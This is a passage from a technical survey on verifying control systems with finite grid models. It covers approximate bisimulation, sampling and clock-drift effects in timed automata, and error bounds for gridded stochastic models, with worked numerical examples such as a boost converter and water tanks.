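The proof pairs a real state x with a grid point q whenever V(x, q) ≤ α₁(ε), which guarantees that they are at most ε apart. In one period V falls to at most e^(−κτ)α₁(ε). Rounding to the grid can then raise V by up to (1 − e^(−κτ))α₁(ε) without breaking the pairing, and γ⁻¹ converts this amount into a distance on the grid. The other term in the minimum ensures that every starting state can be paired with a grid point, since the nearest one may be as far away as η. In the scalar example V is |x − y|, κ is 1, and all three functions are the identity, so the condition reduces to the earlier inequality.

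For any τ and ε, a small enough η meets the condition. Any continuously differentiable V meets the third requirement on a bounded region. Numerical errors in the simulation count as additional rounding, so if the computed end points may be wrong by up to e, the condition applies to η + e instead of η. In the scalar example with τ = 0.1, a grid radius of 0.004 leaves just over 0.0007 for such errors.

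The link between τ and η means that controllers that must react quickly take more computation to synthesize. Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi (2016), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models*, reduce this computation with layered grids, much as Hsu and colleagues do for over-approximations. The controller chooses how long to apply each mode, from τ, τ/2, τ/4 and so on, and each time the duration halves, the grid becomes twice as fine.

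### A voltage converter

Girard, Pola and Tabuada tested their method on a mathematical model of a boost DC-DC converter, a circuit that raises a direct voltage by opening and closing a switch. The state consists of the current through a coil and the voltage across a capacitor, and the two positions of the switch are the modes. In each mode alone, the state would settle at a different point, so the controller has to keep switching to hold it near a target.

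The two modes share a Lyapunov function V that is almost the ordinary distance, but its decay rate κ is only 0.014. With a period of τ = 0.5, V shrinks by about 0.7% per period, and the condition becomes η ≤ ε/145.

The team designed a controller that keeps the finite model's current between 1.3 and 1.7 and its voltage between 5.7 and 5.8, in normalised units with the voltage multiplied by 5. The real system then stays within these limits widened by ε on each side. They tried two grids:

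| Spacing of grid points | Model states | Precision ε | Guaranteed range of current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 85 | 2.6 | −1.3 to 4.3 |
| 0.00025 | 642,001 | 0.026 | 1.274 to 1.726 |

The team acknowledges that the coarse grid's guarantee is useless, but the fine grid gives a useful one. Building and solving the fine grid's model took less than 60 seconds in total, though the system has only two state variables.

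Girard later started from the real safe set, with the current between 1.1 and 1.6 and the scaled voltage between 5.4 and 5.9. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the shrunken set contained 169,744 grid points, and the algorithm finished in two passes. Solving the problem again on the expanded set of 383,161 points gave an upper bound on what any controller could permit. The most permissive controller for the real system lies between the two results, so an engineer can see how much the method may have missed.

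Switching between modes can destroy incremental stability even when each mode has it. In another example from Girard and colleagues, both modes are stable, but alternating between them every time unit makes the system unstable. They fix this by using a separate Lyapunov function for each mode and requiring a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. If a switch can multiply the measured distance by up to μ, the dwell time must exceed (log μ)/κ, so that the distance shrinks by more between switches than it can grow at each one. In the example, μ is √2 and κ is 0.25, which gives a minimum of about 1.39, and the team used 2. The finite model must also record the current mode and the time since the last switch, so it has eight states for each grid point, or 7,696,008 in total, but the whole computation took only about 130 seconds.

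### Systems whose errors do not fade

Many systems are not incrementally stable. For example, two cars that start a metre apart and receive the same commands don't converge. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (2010) requires only a bound on how far trajectories can separate in a given time. Every smooth control system has such a bound on a bounded region. The finite model then includes extra transitions to allow for the separation.

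For ẋ = x + u with τ = 0.1, a real state that starts within 0.05 of a grid point ends up within about 0.055 of the simulated end point. The model therefore has a transition to every grid point within 0.055 + η of that end point, including the grid point nearest to the real state. The real state can then be matched to a new grid point at every step with an error of at most η, so errors do not accumulate. Like an over-approximation, however, the model now contains extra transitions, so controllers still carry over to the real system but proofs of impossibility do not. The paper demonstrates the method on a vehicle that must reach a target without hitting obstacles, and identifies model size as the method's main limitation.

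Feedback can also supply the missing contraction. Pola and Tabuada cite a result that every linear system that feedback can stabilize has a finite model with a one-way approximate match. The unstable scalar system shows how this can work. Let the planner compute a reference trajectory r from ṙ = r + v, where v is the planned input, and let the real system receive

u = v − 2(x − r)

Subtracting the two equations gives ė = −e for the tracking error e = x − r. The error now shrinks as it did in the stable example, so the same limits on η apply. With ε = 0.05, the correction never exceeds 0.1, and the planner must leave that much of the available input unused. The tracking controller also has to measure x itself, whereas a controller based on a feedback refinement relation needs only the cell number.

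A digital controller cannot update the correction continuously. If it holds the correction constant for each sampling period τ, the error is multiplied by 2 − e^τ every period. At τ = 0.1 this factor is about 0.895, slightly smaller than the 0.905 that continuous feedback gives. When τ exceeds log 3, about 1.1, the factor is below −1, so the error grows again. Whether the finite model can track this system therefore depends on the sampling period as well as the feedback law.

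Approximate bisimulation matches each move of one system with a move of the other, but Pola and Tabuada point out that it does not distinguish the controller's inputs from disturbances. A match might therefore depend on a favourable disturbance, which the controller cannot choose. Pola and Tabuada instead use an alternating version, in which the match must hold whatever disturbance occurs, and prove that incrementally stable systems with disturbances have finite models that match them in this sense.

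In the stable scalar example, a disturbance of up to w in the rate of change can keep the real state as far as w from an undisturbed model, even without rounding. The condition on the grid radius η becomes η ≤ (1 − e^(−τ))(ε − w). With w = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the largest allowed radius falls from about 0.0048 to 0.0029, and no grid can give a precision of 0.02 or better.

### Tracking models and over-approximating grids

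An over-approximating grid is often much smaller than a tracking model when the goal is only to prove safety. For the earlier system ẋ = −x + u, with the safe band |x| ≤ 1, τ = 0.1 and no input, a single cell from −1 to 1 is enough, because after one period every state in it lies between about −0.905 and 0.905. The tracking model with ε = 0.05 needs about 200 grid points to prove the same thing.

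The extra points give a more accurate prediction. Suppose the over-approximation has ten cells instead of one. States in the cell from 0.8 to 1 move to between about 0.72 and 0.905 in one period, so some are still in the cell. The model therefore contains a run that stays there forever, although the real system leaves within three periods. The tracking model stays within 0.05 of the real state at every sampling instant, so it can also show how soon the state reaches a given region.

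An over-approximating grid needs only a growth bound, which may allow the states in a cell to move apart. A tracking model with a two-way match needs a Lyapunov function that proves incremental stability, and such a function may be hard to find for a nonlinear system. If the stability is weak, as in the converter, the tracking model's grid has to be very fine.

The controllers also differ in how much they compute while running. Girard's original controller must find every grid point paired with the current state, and the converter with ε = 0.026 has more than 30,000 such points. Girard's *Low-Complexity Switching Controllers for Safety using Symbolic Models* changes the pairing to depend only on the cell number, so the whole table can be computed in advance. In the scalar example, this change requires a grid three times as fine.

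A two-way match is most useful when an over-approximating grid yields no controller and an engineer must decide whether to refine the grid or change the machine. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends such matches to networks of random systems for this reason. If the system is incrementally stable, solving the tracking model on the expanded safe set can show that refinement is futile. If this also yields no controller, no finer grid will help at the same sampling period and with the same inputs.

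## What happens between samples and when clocks drift

The over-approximating grid and the tracking model both describe the real system only at sampling instants spaced exactly τ apart. But the system keeps moving between samples, and real clocks run slightly fast or slow.

### Motion between samples

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and a computer checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The car moves 3 metres between checks, so it can be 1.5 metres in front of a thin post at one check and 1.5 metres past it at the next. It is clear of the post at every check, although it has driven through it. (Aircraft studies that look for collisions once a second have the same gap.)

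If the system has a top speed M, a safety margin closes the gap. It is enough that at every sample the state is more than Mτ/2 from the unsafe set. The proof takes two lines:

1. Every instant is within τ/2 of some sample, so the state at that instant is at most Mτ/2 from its position at that sample.
2. That position is more than Mτ/2 from the unsafe set, so the state has not reached the set.

For the car, the margin is 1.5 metres. The post shows that no smaller margin works for every system with the same top speed. The proof relies on the samples both before and after each instant. If the next sample isn't known to be safe, the margin must be Mτ, which is 3 metres for the car.

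This margin is added to the grid's error. In a tracking model with precision ε, the model's state must stay more than ε + Mτ/2 from the unsafe set.

The speed margin is often much larger than necessary. In the voltage converter that Girard, Pola and Tabuada controlled, the current changes at a rate of up to about 0.31 and τ is 0.5, so the current's margin is about 0.078, three times the fine grid's precision of 0.026. But the circuit's equations imply that near the target, the current and the voltage each move in only one direction during a period, whichever way the switch is set. Each therefore stays between its values at the start and end of the period, and the guaranteed range needs no extra margin.

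Reachability tools, which compute sets that enclose every state a system can reach, also use more than the top speed. Such a tool encloses the possible states at the start and end of a period, then takes the smallest convex set that contains both enclosures. This set includes the straight line from each starting state to its end state. The real trajectory may curve away from this line, but if the acceleration is at most A, it stays within Aτ²/8 of it. The tool enlarges the convex set by this amount so that it covers the whole period.

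For a car whose acceleration, including from steering and braking, is at most 8 metres per second squared, the enlargement is 1 centimetre. The tool detects the collision with the post because the post lies on the line between the two positions. It can also prove that a path passing 2 centimetres to the side of the post is clear, which is not possible with the speed margin. Halving the period halves the speed margin but reduces this enlargement to a quarter.

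The same calculation works with an over-approximating grid. For each cell and input, the tool computes the enlarged set and discards the input for that cell if the set touches the unsafe region. The proof by induction over sampling instants then also covers the motion between them.

Yu and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Robust approximate symbolic models for a class of continuous-time uncertain nonlinear systems*, point out that most methods for building finite models do not guarantee that the model stays close to the real system between sampling instants. Their method divides space into cells but leaves time continuous. A feedback law steers the real system towards the model's state and keeps the distance between them within a bound at every instant. The bound depends on the initial distance, the grid radius and the largest disturbance. But the feedback law needs the real state at every instant,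 and a digital controller can only sample it.

### Requirements that mention times

Sampling can also affect requirements with deadlines. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) studies a logic for requirements such as "whenever p holds, q holds at some point between 2 and 5 seconds later". One example is the formula □[1,2] p, which means that p holds throughout the interval from time 1 to time 2. If no sample falls in that interval, the formula is true of the sampled version of every signal, including one for which p is false the whole time.

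They prove that a check on the samples is valid for the continuous signal under these conditions:

- The signal changes by at most E(d) during any time d. For a signal whose rate of change is at most M, E(d) is Md.
- The longest gap between samples, Δτ, is shorter than the time windows in the formula. A gap of less than a third of the shortest window is enough. A window that consists of a single instant is therefore not allowed.
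- If the recording is finite, it is long enough to settle every part of the formula.

The method first makes the formula stricter. If something must happen at some point in a window, the window shrinks by Δτ at each end, and if something must hold throughout a window, the window grows by the same amount. The method then computes the stricter formula's robustness, which is roughly how far the sampled values could move before the formula might become false. If the robustness exceeds E(Δτ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

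In one example, the signal is sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Whenever the signal reaches 1.5 during the first 9π/2 time units, it must fall to −1 or below between π and 2π time units later. The signal changes at a rate of at most 3, so E(0.2) is 0.6. The robustness is 0.7428, which exceeds 0.6, so the requirement holds in continuous time. Noise makes the test harder to pass because it increases E. In another example, with a step of 0.5, noise of up to 0.1 adds 0.2 to E, bringing it to 1.7, and the robustness of 1.7372 only just exceeds that.

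With a top speed M, this method needs a margin of MΔτ, twice the margin for plain safety, because the theorem shows that the formula holds for a full step on either side of each sample. If the robustness is too small, the theorem proves nothing about the continuous signal, and the engineer can try a shorter step. The theorem also applies to one signal at a time, which suits tests and simulations, but a safety proof has to establish the margin for every run.

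### Inputs that the controller holds too long

A controller can also cause a violation between samples by holding an input that was safe when it chose it. This is a problem for control barrier functions. Such a function h(x) is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At every instant, the controller must choose an input for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall. If the inequality always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

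Consider a drone that must stay within 50 metres of its operator and can fly in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. Let x be its position relative to the operator and u its velocity, and let

h = (50² − |x|²)/2, so that dh/dt = −x·u

On the boundary, h is zero, and the condition allows the drone to fly along the tangent. With continuous control this is safe, because the drone keeps turning and follows the circle. But if the controller holds the velocity for 0.1 seconds, the drone flies 1 metre in a straight line and ends up about 50.01 metres from the centre. A shorter period reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it.

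The controller can keep the safety condition true between samples by enforcing a stricter one at each sample. Let ψ = dh/dt + αh, which the original condition requires to be at least zero, and let K be the fastest rate at which ψ can fall while the input is constant. If ψ is at least Kτ whenever the controller chooses an input, where τ is the sampling period, then ψ stays at least zero until the next sample. The original condition therefore holds at every instant, and the safety proof remains valid.

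For the drone with α = 1, ψ can fall at a rate of at most 10² + 50 × 10 = 600, so the margin is 60. The drone must therefore fly inwards at 1.2 metres per second or more when it is on the boundary. This is stricter than necessary, because a drone flying at full speed needs an inward component of only 0.1 metres per second to be exactly back on the circle at the end of the period.

Such a crude bound can rule out every input. With a sampling period of 1 second, the margin would require an inward speed of 12 metres per second. The drone cannot fly that fast, although an inward speed of 1 metre per second would still be enough. An engineer can avoid this problem by sampling faster, or by predicting the motion over the coming period instead of using one worst-case rate everywhere.

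### When whole-number times are enough

Some models, such as timed automata, need no margin between samples because only their clocks advance between events. In *What good are digital clocks?* (1992), Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli asked what a proof that considers only whole-number times establishes about such a system.

Their method rounds the times of events. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1, and round each event's time down if its fractional part is at most the threshold, and up otherwise. Each threshold gives one digitization of the run. Misra (2018), in *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics*, sets out the two conditions under which a whole-number check is enough:

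1. Every digitization of a run of the system is also a run of the system.
2. If every digitization of a run meets the requirement, the run itself meets it.

The proof starts with any run of the system. By the first condition, the run's digitizations are also runs of the system, and since their events happen at whole-number times, the check has covered them. They all meet the requirement, so by the second condition the original run does too.

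Timed automata meet the first condition if they compare clocks with whole numbers using only ≤ and ≥. Many common requirements meet the second, including deadlines such as "b happens within 5 seconds of a". If a happens at 0.7 and b at 5.9, b is 0.2 seconds late. Rounding with a threshold of 0.8 changes these times to 0 and 6, so the check also finds a violation. Requirements that concern only the order of states also meet the second condition.

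The requirement "b happens either together with a or exactly 1 second later" fails this condition. If a happens at 0 seconds and b at 0.5 seconds, the run violates the requirement. But rounding moves b to either 0 or 1, and both digitizations satisfy it.

The first condition can fail too. *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Henzinger, 1991) describes a system whose only behaviour is a change of state at time 0.5. If times must be whole numbers, the system has no runs, so it passes every check. Strict comparisons can cause the same problem, for instance if an event must happen after time 0 and before time 1. Replacing < with ≤ fixes this by over-approximating the model, which makes the check sound but possibly conservative.

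Ouaknine and Worrell's *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata* proves that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton meets the first condition, but that no algorithm can decide the second for every requirement that a timed automaton expresses. Sampling methods for richer logics have a similar limit. Furia, Pradella and Rossi's *Automated Verification of Dense-Time MTL Specifications via Discrete-Time Approximation* notes that its reduction turns an undecidable problem into a decidable one, so the reduction must leave some formulas without an answer.

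A whole-number check can be informative even when the second condition fails. Henzinger explains that if the check shows a system is in state a whenever a digital clock reads 1, then the system is in state a at every moment between times 0 and 2, because each moment in that interval rounds to 1 under some threshold.

### Safe only with perfect clocks

Digitization extends a proof from whole-number times to real-valued times, but the extended proof still assumes perfect clocks. Some timed automata that are safe with perfect clocks become unsafe with any drift, however small.

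Suppose an arm and a press take turns. The arm puts a part in the press and withdraws, and then the press closes. Each withdrawal comes at most 2 seconds after the previous one, and each closing comes at least 2 seconds after the previous one. The first closing comes at least 1 second after the first withdrawal. An accident happens if the press closes at the exact moment the arm withdraws.

With perfect clocks, the press cannot close on the arm. If the first withdrawal happens at time 0, then after n further rounds the arm has withdrawn by time 2n and the press closes no earlier than 2n + 1, so the gap is always at least 1 second. Because the model uses no strict comparisons and the requirement concerns only whether the system enters an accident state, a check at whole-number times correctly finds the system safe.

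Now suppose the arm's clock runs slow by a small fraction ε and the press's clock runs fast by the same fraction. Each round, the arm may then withdraw about 2ε seconds later and the press may close about 2ε seconds earlier. The gap shrinks by about 4ε seconds per round and can disappear after about 1/(4ε) rounds. If ε is 0.01%, that takes 2,500 rounds, or less than an hour and a half. Better clocks delay the accident but do not prevent it. If ε is one part in a million, the gap can disappear in nearly six days.

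In *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues therefore change what a proof has to establish. They widen every timing condition by an amount Δ, so that "at most 2" becomes "at most 2 + Δ" and "at least 2" becomes "at least 2 − Δ", and they let each clock run fast or slow by up to a fraction ε. An automaton is robustly safe if, for some positive Δ and ε, it still never reaches a bad state. The press fails this test. It would pass if, for example, the arm had to wait in every round for a signal that the press had opened, and the press then waited a full second after the arm withdrew. Timing errors would then no longer carry over from one round to the next.

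Testing smaller and smaller values of Δ and ε cannot rule out that a still smaller value would work. De Wulf and colleagues instead use an algorithm that Puri developed for clock drift, which computes the states that remain reachable however small the drift is. They prove that widening the timing conditions, with or without drift, leads to the same set of states. They also prove that if this set contains no bad state, then some positive Δ and ε are safe. Robust safety is therefore decidable, but this algorithm is impractical because it builds a graph whose size grows exponentially with that of the automaton.

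A robust proof also indicates what hardware is good enough. Suppose the controller repeatedly reads its clock, evaluates the timing conditions and acts, taking at most ΔL each time, and the clock updates at least every ΔP. If the clock does not drift, the proof carries over to this hardware when

Δ > 3ΔL + 4ΔP

If both times are 1 millisecond, the automaton must remain safe when its timing conditions are widened by more than 7 milliseconds. Bouyer, Markey and Reynier's *Robust Model-Checking of Linear-Time Properties in Timed Automata* extends this approach from safety to other requirements on how a run unfolds.

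The widening treats all timing errors alike, so it can reject a controller that would work on a particular machine. Modeling that machine's clocks and delays explicitly is more precise, but De Wulf and colleagues warn that such models tend to become very large, and early in a design the engineers may not know which hardware they will use.

Ouaknine and Worrell examine an older robust semantics that accepts a run only if nearly all slightly different runs are possible too. Because it ignores behaviour that depends on exact timing, a safety proof that uses it would miss an accident that needs such timing. They also show that this semantics makes some questions about whole-number times undecidable, so it is virtually impossible to combine with digitization.

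Drift matters less if the machine runs for a limited time. Swaminathan, Fränzle and Katoen show that for timed automata without strict comparisons, the standard analysis is exact for robust safety over any finite lifetime. In the press example, if the operators stop and realign the machine after N rounds, any drift below about 1/(4N) is harmless, which is 0.025% for 1,000 rounds. The standard analysis does not provide this limit, so someone has to calculate it separately for the chosen lifetime.

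### Infinitely many events in a finite time

A timed model can also be safe because its controller does something no machine can do. De Wulf and colleagues note that a controller that is correct in the model may be impossible to build if, for example, it relies on Zeno behaviour (infinitely many events in a finite time) or has to act faster and faster.

Two water tanks each lose 2 litres per minute, and one hose supplies 3 litres per minute to one tank at a time. Neither level may fall below a minimum mark, and each tank starts with 5 litres above it. The controller moves the hose to a tank whenever that tank's level reaches the mark. The first four moves happen at 2.5, 6.25, 8.125 and about 9.06 minutes, and each interval between moves is half as long as the one before.

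Both levels are at or above the mark after each of these switches, so a proof by induction over the switches succeeds. But the two tanks together lose 1 litre per minute, and the reserve is gone after 10 minutes. All of the infinitely many switches happen before then, so the model's time never gets past 10 minutes and the model never reaches the violation.

Henzinger's thesis excludes this by requiring that time in every run eventually pass any given limit. The fixed sampling period of the earlier finite models also excludes it, as does a minimum time between switches. With either of these restrictions, the hose controller fails before the tenth minute, as it should.

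### Late samples and late switches

The press is vulnerable because its timing errors accumulate. In an incrementally stable system, the effects of old timing errors fade, as do those of old rounding errors, so a tracking model can tolerate some irregular timing.

Kader, Girard and Saoud (2018), in *Symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems with aperiodic time sampling*, ask when a model built for one sampling period remains valid if the actual period varies. Suppose the model moves from grid point q to grid point q′. In the system ẋ = −x + u, let x(t) be the state that the real equation reaches from q after time t. The move remains valid for an actual period t if

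|x(t) − q′| ≤ (1 − e^(−t))ε

If the sample comes too early, the state may not be close enough to q′, and the old error has had less time to fade. If it comes too late, the state may have passed q′. Each move therefore has its own range of acceptable sampling periods.

A finer grid allows more delay. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the grid radius can be at most about 0.0048, and at that maximum the general bound from Kader and colleagues allows no delay. If the state moves at a speed of at most 1, the bound allows a sample to be about 0.0008 late with a radius of 0.004, which is less than 1% of the period, and about 0.0028 late with a radius of 0.002.

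Kader and colleagues used the largest permitted radius for the converter, with a period of 0.5, but they computed the acceptable range of periods separately for each move. The period could still vary, because an end point is often closer to its grid point than the full radius. In a simulation that drew the periods at random from these ranges, the state stayed within the safe limits.

They also built a model that deliberately samples at irregular intervals. Each move starts at a grid point and ends as soon as the simulated state is close enough to a grid point to preserve the precision. In the converter example, the longest move took 0.3 time units instead of 0.5, and the resulting controller worked from a much larger set of starting states. The match for this model is only one-way, unlike the match for the periodic model.

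Delays can also occur after the controller decides, for instance when a command crosses a network. *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (Kido, Sedwards and Hasuo, 2017) bounds the resulting error in two steps. The first compares the delayed system with an ideal one that switches on time, which gives a precision ε₁. The second compares the ideal system with a grid model, which gives a precision ε₂. Both steps use the same Lyapunov function, and a controller designed on the grid works for the delayed system with precision ε₁ + ε₂.

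Even short delays can increase the error bound considerably. Suppose that in the system ẋ = −x + u the inputs differ by at most 1, the period is 0.1, and each switch may come up to 0.003 late. In each period, a delay then adds at most 0.003 to the distance between the delayed and the ideal system, while the existing distance shrinks by 9.5%. The distance therefore stays below 0.003/0.095, or about 0.032. Adding this to a grid precision of 0.05 gives an error bound of 0.082, so a delay of 3% of the period raises the bound by more than 60%. Such delays are realistic. Kido and colleagues report that control systems in cars commonly switch every 4 to 8 milliseconds, and that network delays can vary by up to 120 microseconds, which is 3% of the shorter period.

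## Bounds on the probability of failure from gridded random models

The disturbances in the earlier sections all had a known limit. Gusts of wind, sensor noise and household water demand often have no useful limit, so engineers describe them with a probability distribution. The safety claim must then be probabilistic too.

### Safe with probability p over N steps

Consider a system whose equation already includes its controller:

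x⁺ = 0.5x + w

At each step, w is a new random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The safe band is |x| ≤ 2. A normal distribution has no largest value, so w can push the state out of the band from any point in one step. An over-approximating grid would have a transition from every cell to the outside, so the algorithm would discard every cell. Yet with σ = 0.5, a state that starts at 0 stays in the band for ten steps with probability above 99.5%.

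In *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, Abate, Katoen and colleagues therefore call a starting state safe with a given probability if the system has at least that probability of staying in the safe set at every step up to N. N has to be specified because the risk of leaving accumulates over time. In the example, the state has at least a 0.006% chance of leaving at each step, wherever it is in the band, and the chance that it is still inside after 100,000 steps is below 0.2%.

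Mathematicians call this a Markov process, because the next state depends only on the current state and on chance. Its transition density t(y|x) describes how likely the next state is to be near y when the current state is x. Let A be the safe set, and let V_k(x) be the probability of staying in A from step k to step N, starting from x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 for every x in A. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

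V_k(x) = ∫_A V_{k+1}(y) t(y|x) dy

This averages the probability of staying safe for the remaining steps over all possible safe next states. V_0(x) is the probability required for the claim. The integrals rarely have a closed formula, so computing them usually requires a finite approximation.

### The finite chain and its error

To build the finite version, Abate and Katoen's team divide A into cells and choose a point in each, such as its centre. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the probability that the real system, started at the first cell's chosen point, lands in the second cell. Everything outside A becomes a single state that the chain never leaves. The integral then becomes a sum.

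This chain lets one point stand for a whole cell, just as the model in the false proof did. Here the shortcut comes with an error bound, provided that the density changes gradually with x. Soudjani and Abate, in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and the Verification*, assume a Lipschitz constant h such that, for all x, x′ and y in A,

|t(y|x) − t(y|x′)| ≤ h‖x − x′‖

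The bound then takes three steps:

1. Moving the starting point from x to the centre c of its cell changes V_k by at most ∫_A |t(y|x) − t(y|c)| dy, because V_{k+1} is never more than 1.
2. The integrand is at most hη, where η is the grid radius. The change is therefore at most h·vol(A)·η, where vol(A) is the length, area or volume of the safe set.
3. The chain also uses its own approximate values for the next step. Averaging cannot enlarge their error, so the error at step k is at most the error at step k + 1 plus h·vol(A)·η.

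The error at step N is zero, so after N steps backwards

|true probability − computed probability| ≤ N·h·vol(A)·η

Soudjani and Abate allow the chosen point to be anywhere in its cell, so their formula has the cell's diameter instead of η. The bound covers the state only at sampling instants, so the motion between them still needs a margin.

### A useful bound and a vacuous one

For x⁺ = ax + w with normal noise, h is about 0.242|a|/σ². In the example with σ = 0.5, this is 0.484, and vol(A) is 4. With 400 cells, each 0.01 wide, η is 0.005, and the error over ten steps is at most

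10 × 0.484 × 4 × 0.005 ≈ 0.097

The chain is safe with a probability of just over 99.5%, so the real system is safe with a probability of at least about 90%. Using ten times as many cells would bring the error below 0.01.

Reducing the noise to σ = 0.05 makes the system far safer, since the edge of the band is then about 35 standard deviations from the centre of the state's long-run distribution. But h becomes 100 times as large and the bound becomes 9.7, which is useless because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. With little noise, the density is a tall, narrow peak, so a shift of a fraction of a cell greatly changes its value at a given point. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) notes that the bound grows without limit as the noise shrinks.

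The bound is loose partly because the second step multiplies the density's steepest slope by the whole volume. Calculating the integral directly gives a change of at most Hη, where H = 2|a|/(σ√(2π)). The total error is then at most NHη, which is 0.04 for the noisier system and 0.40 for the quieter one.

Lavaei and colleagues use a constant of this form for a heated room over 100 steps. With cells 0.005 degrees wide, the error is at most 0.19 for a given controller. If the finite model is also used to find the best controller, the bound rises to 17.02, because the constant must then cover changes in the heater setting, which affect the next temperature far more than changes in the current temperature do.

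Soudjani and Abate reduce the error by using a separate constant for each pair of cells and splitting the cells where the error is largest. The tool *StocHy* (2019) also offers this kind of refinement. Even with refinement, extra variables require more computation. Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) demonstrate their tool *FAUST²* on room cooling over just three steps. They set the allowed error to 0.5 with two state variables and to 12 with three, choosing 12 so that they could display the grid.

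Even a small additive error can be too large when failures are rare. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two self-driving cars moving into the same lane. In one setting, a simulation method designed for rare events estimated the collision probability at about 5 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary simulation found no collisions. A finite model with an error bound of 0.01 could not show that this risk is below 1%.

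### Why infinite horizons need more structure

The standard bound grows in proportion to the number of steps N, so it gives no information about the probability of staying safe forever. Smaller cells do not help, because any nonzero error per step eventually adds up to more than 1.

Over an infinite horizon, the probability of staying safe depends on whether the safe set contains an absorbing set, which the system can stay in forever with probability 1. Lavaei and colleagues report a theorem that if a closed and bounded safe set contains no absorbing set, the probability of staying in it forever is zero from every starting state. If it contains one, the probability is positive from at least some states. The system x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with normal noise w, is an example of the first case.

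A grid can give the wrong probability of staying safe forever. In the system x⁺ = wx, where w is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the point 0 is absorbing because the noise has no effect there. The safe band is again |x| ≤ 2. If 0 is the centre of a cell, the chain stays in that cell forever once it arrives. If 0 lies on the border between two cells, the chain can eventually leave the band from every cell, so its probability of staying safe forever is zero. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) warns that methods based on fine grids can overlook absorbing states.

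A certificate can bound the probability of failure in this example without a grid. The average of x² halves at every step because the average of w² is 0.5. If the expected value of a non-negative quantity never rises, the probability that the quantity ever reaches a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. Leaving the band requires x² to exceed 4, so from x = 0.1 the probability of ever leaving is at most 0.01/4, or 0.25%. If the expected value can rise by up to c per step, the bound increases by cN/L and so again depends on the horizon N.

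Another approach is to calculate the probability of reaching an absorbing set within a finite time without leaving the safe set. This requires finding the absorbing set first, which Lavaei and colleagues list as an open problem for continuous systems in general.

### Putting the error into the transition probabilities

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which a controller chooses an input at each step. An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of a single value. These bounds hold for every state in the cell where the transition starts, so the finite model needs no separate error term.

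The example with σ = 0.5 needs only three cells: −2 to −1, −1 to 1, and 1 to 2. The probability of staying in the middle cell is between 84.0% and 95.5%, depending on the exact state, and the probability of leaving the band from there is at most 0.135%. From an outer cell, the probability of returning to the middle cell is at least 50.0%, and the probability of leaving the band is at most 2.3%.

To find a guaranteed probability, the algorithm works backwards as before, but at every step it uses the worst probabilities that lie within their intervals and add up to 1. It finds them by giving each successor its lowest probability, then assigning the remainder, starting with the most dangerous successor. After ten steps, the guaranteed probability from the middle cell is 94.5%. The real system's probabilities are always among those allowed, so this figure needs no correction.

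With σ = 0.05, the chance of leaving the middle cell falls below 10⁻²³ per step, so the chance of leaving the band within ten steps is below 10⁻²². If the noise never exceeds 0.5, every state in the middle cell stays there, and the interval model proves that the system is safe at every future step.

Intervals take more work to compute, because finding the lowest and highest probabilities of each transition requires an optimisation over the whole cell. They can also be conservative, since the opponent may act as if the state were at the worst point in its cell at every step. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) found that the success rate in simulation was closer to the guaranteed upper bound than to the lower one in its benchmarks. It proposes models that fix the probability of reaching a group of cells and let the opponent choose only the cell within that group. These models were the fastest to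 build in all its case studies.

When the equations are unknown, engineers can estimate the intervals from samples. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for nonlinear systems with a known bound on their Lipschitz constant. Its enclosures can be so large that they include transitions that never occur in the data, so some intervals start at zero. Guarantees based on samples also involve a second probability, the chance that the samples were misleading.

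### Allowing a distance error and a probability error

Approximate bisimulation allows a fixed distance between two systems, while the standard bound allows a difference in probability. An (ε, δ)-simulation relation allows both. It pairs real states with model states under two conditions:

1. The outputs of a pair are at most ε apart.
2. For every input to the model, the real system has an input such that the next states are again a pair with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

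The second condition lets the designer link the random numbers behind the two systems, as long as each system on its own keeps its correct probabilities. The pairing breaks within N steps with probability at most Nδ. So if the model has probability p of staying in the safe set shrunk by ε, the real system has probability at least p − Nδ of staying in the original safe set.

One of two simple ways to link the example to its model on the grid of 400 cells is to use the same w in both. The distance between the two states then halves at each step, and rounding adds at most 0.005, so the distance never exceeds 0.01. This gives ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, whatever the noise.

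The other way is to require the real state to be in the model's current cell, which gives ε = 0.005. The means of the two next states are then at most 0.0025 apart. We can link the noises so that both systems land on the same point before rounding, except with a probability of about 0.002 for σ = 0.5 or 0.02 for σ = 0.05. Over ten steps, the error is about 0.02 for σ = 0.5 or 0.2 for σ = 0.05.

Using the same noise keeps ε bounded only because the system brings its states closer together. The other link still works if the factor is raised from 0.5 to 1.5, although δ triples. This is why the standard bound, which also concerns only probability, does not require stability.

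The table compares the guaranteed probability of staying in the band for ten steps from 0.

| Method | Cells | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bound with h | 400 | 90% | no guarantee |
| Standard bound with H | 400 | 96% | 60% |
| Intervals | 3 | 94.5% | almost 100% |
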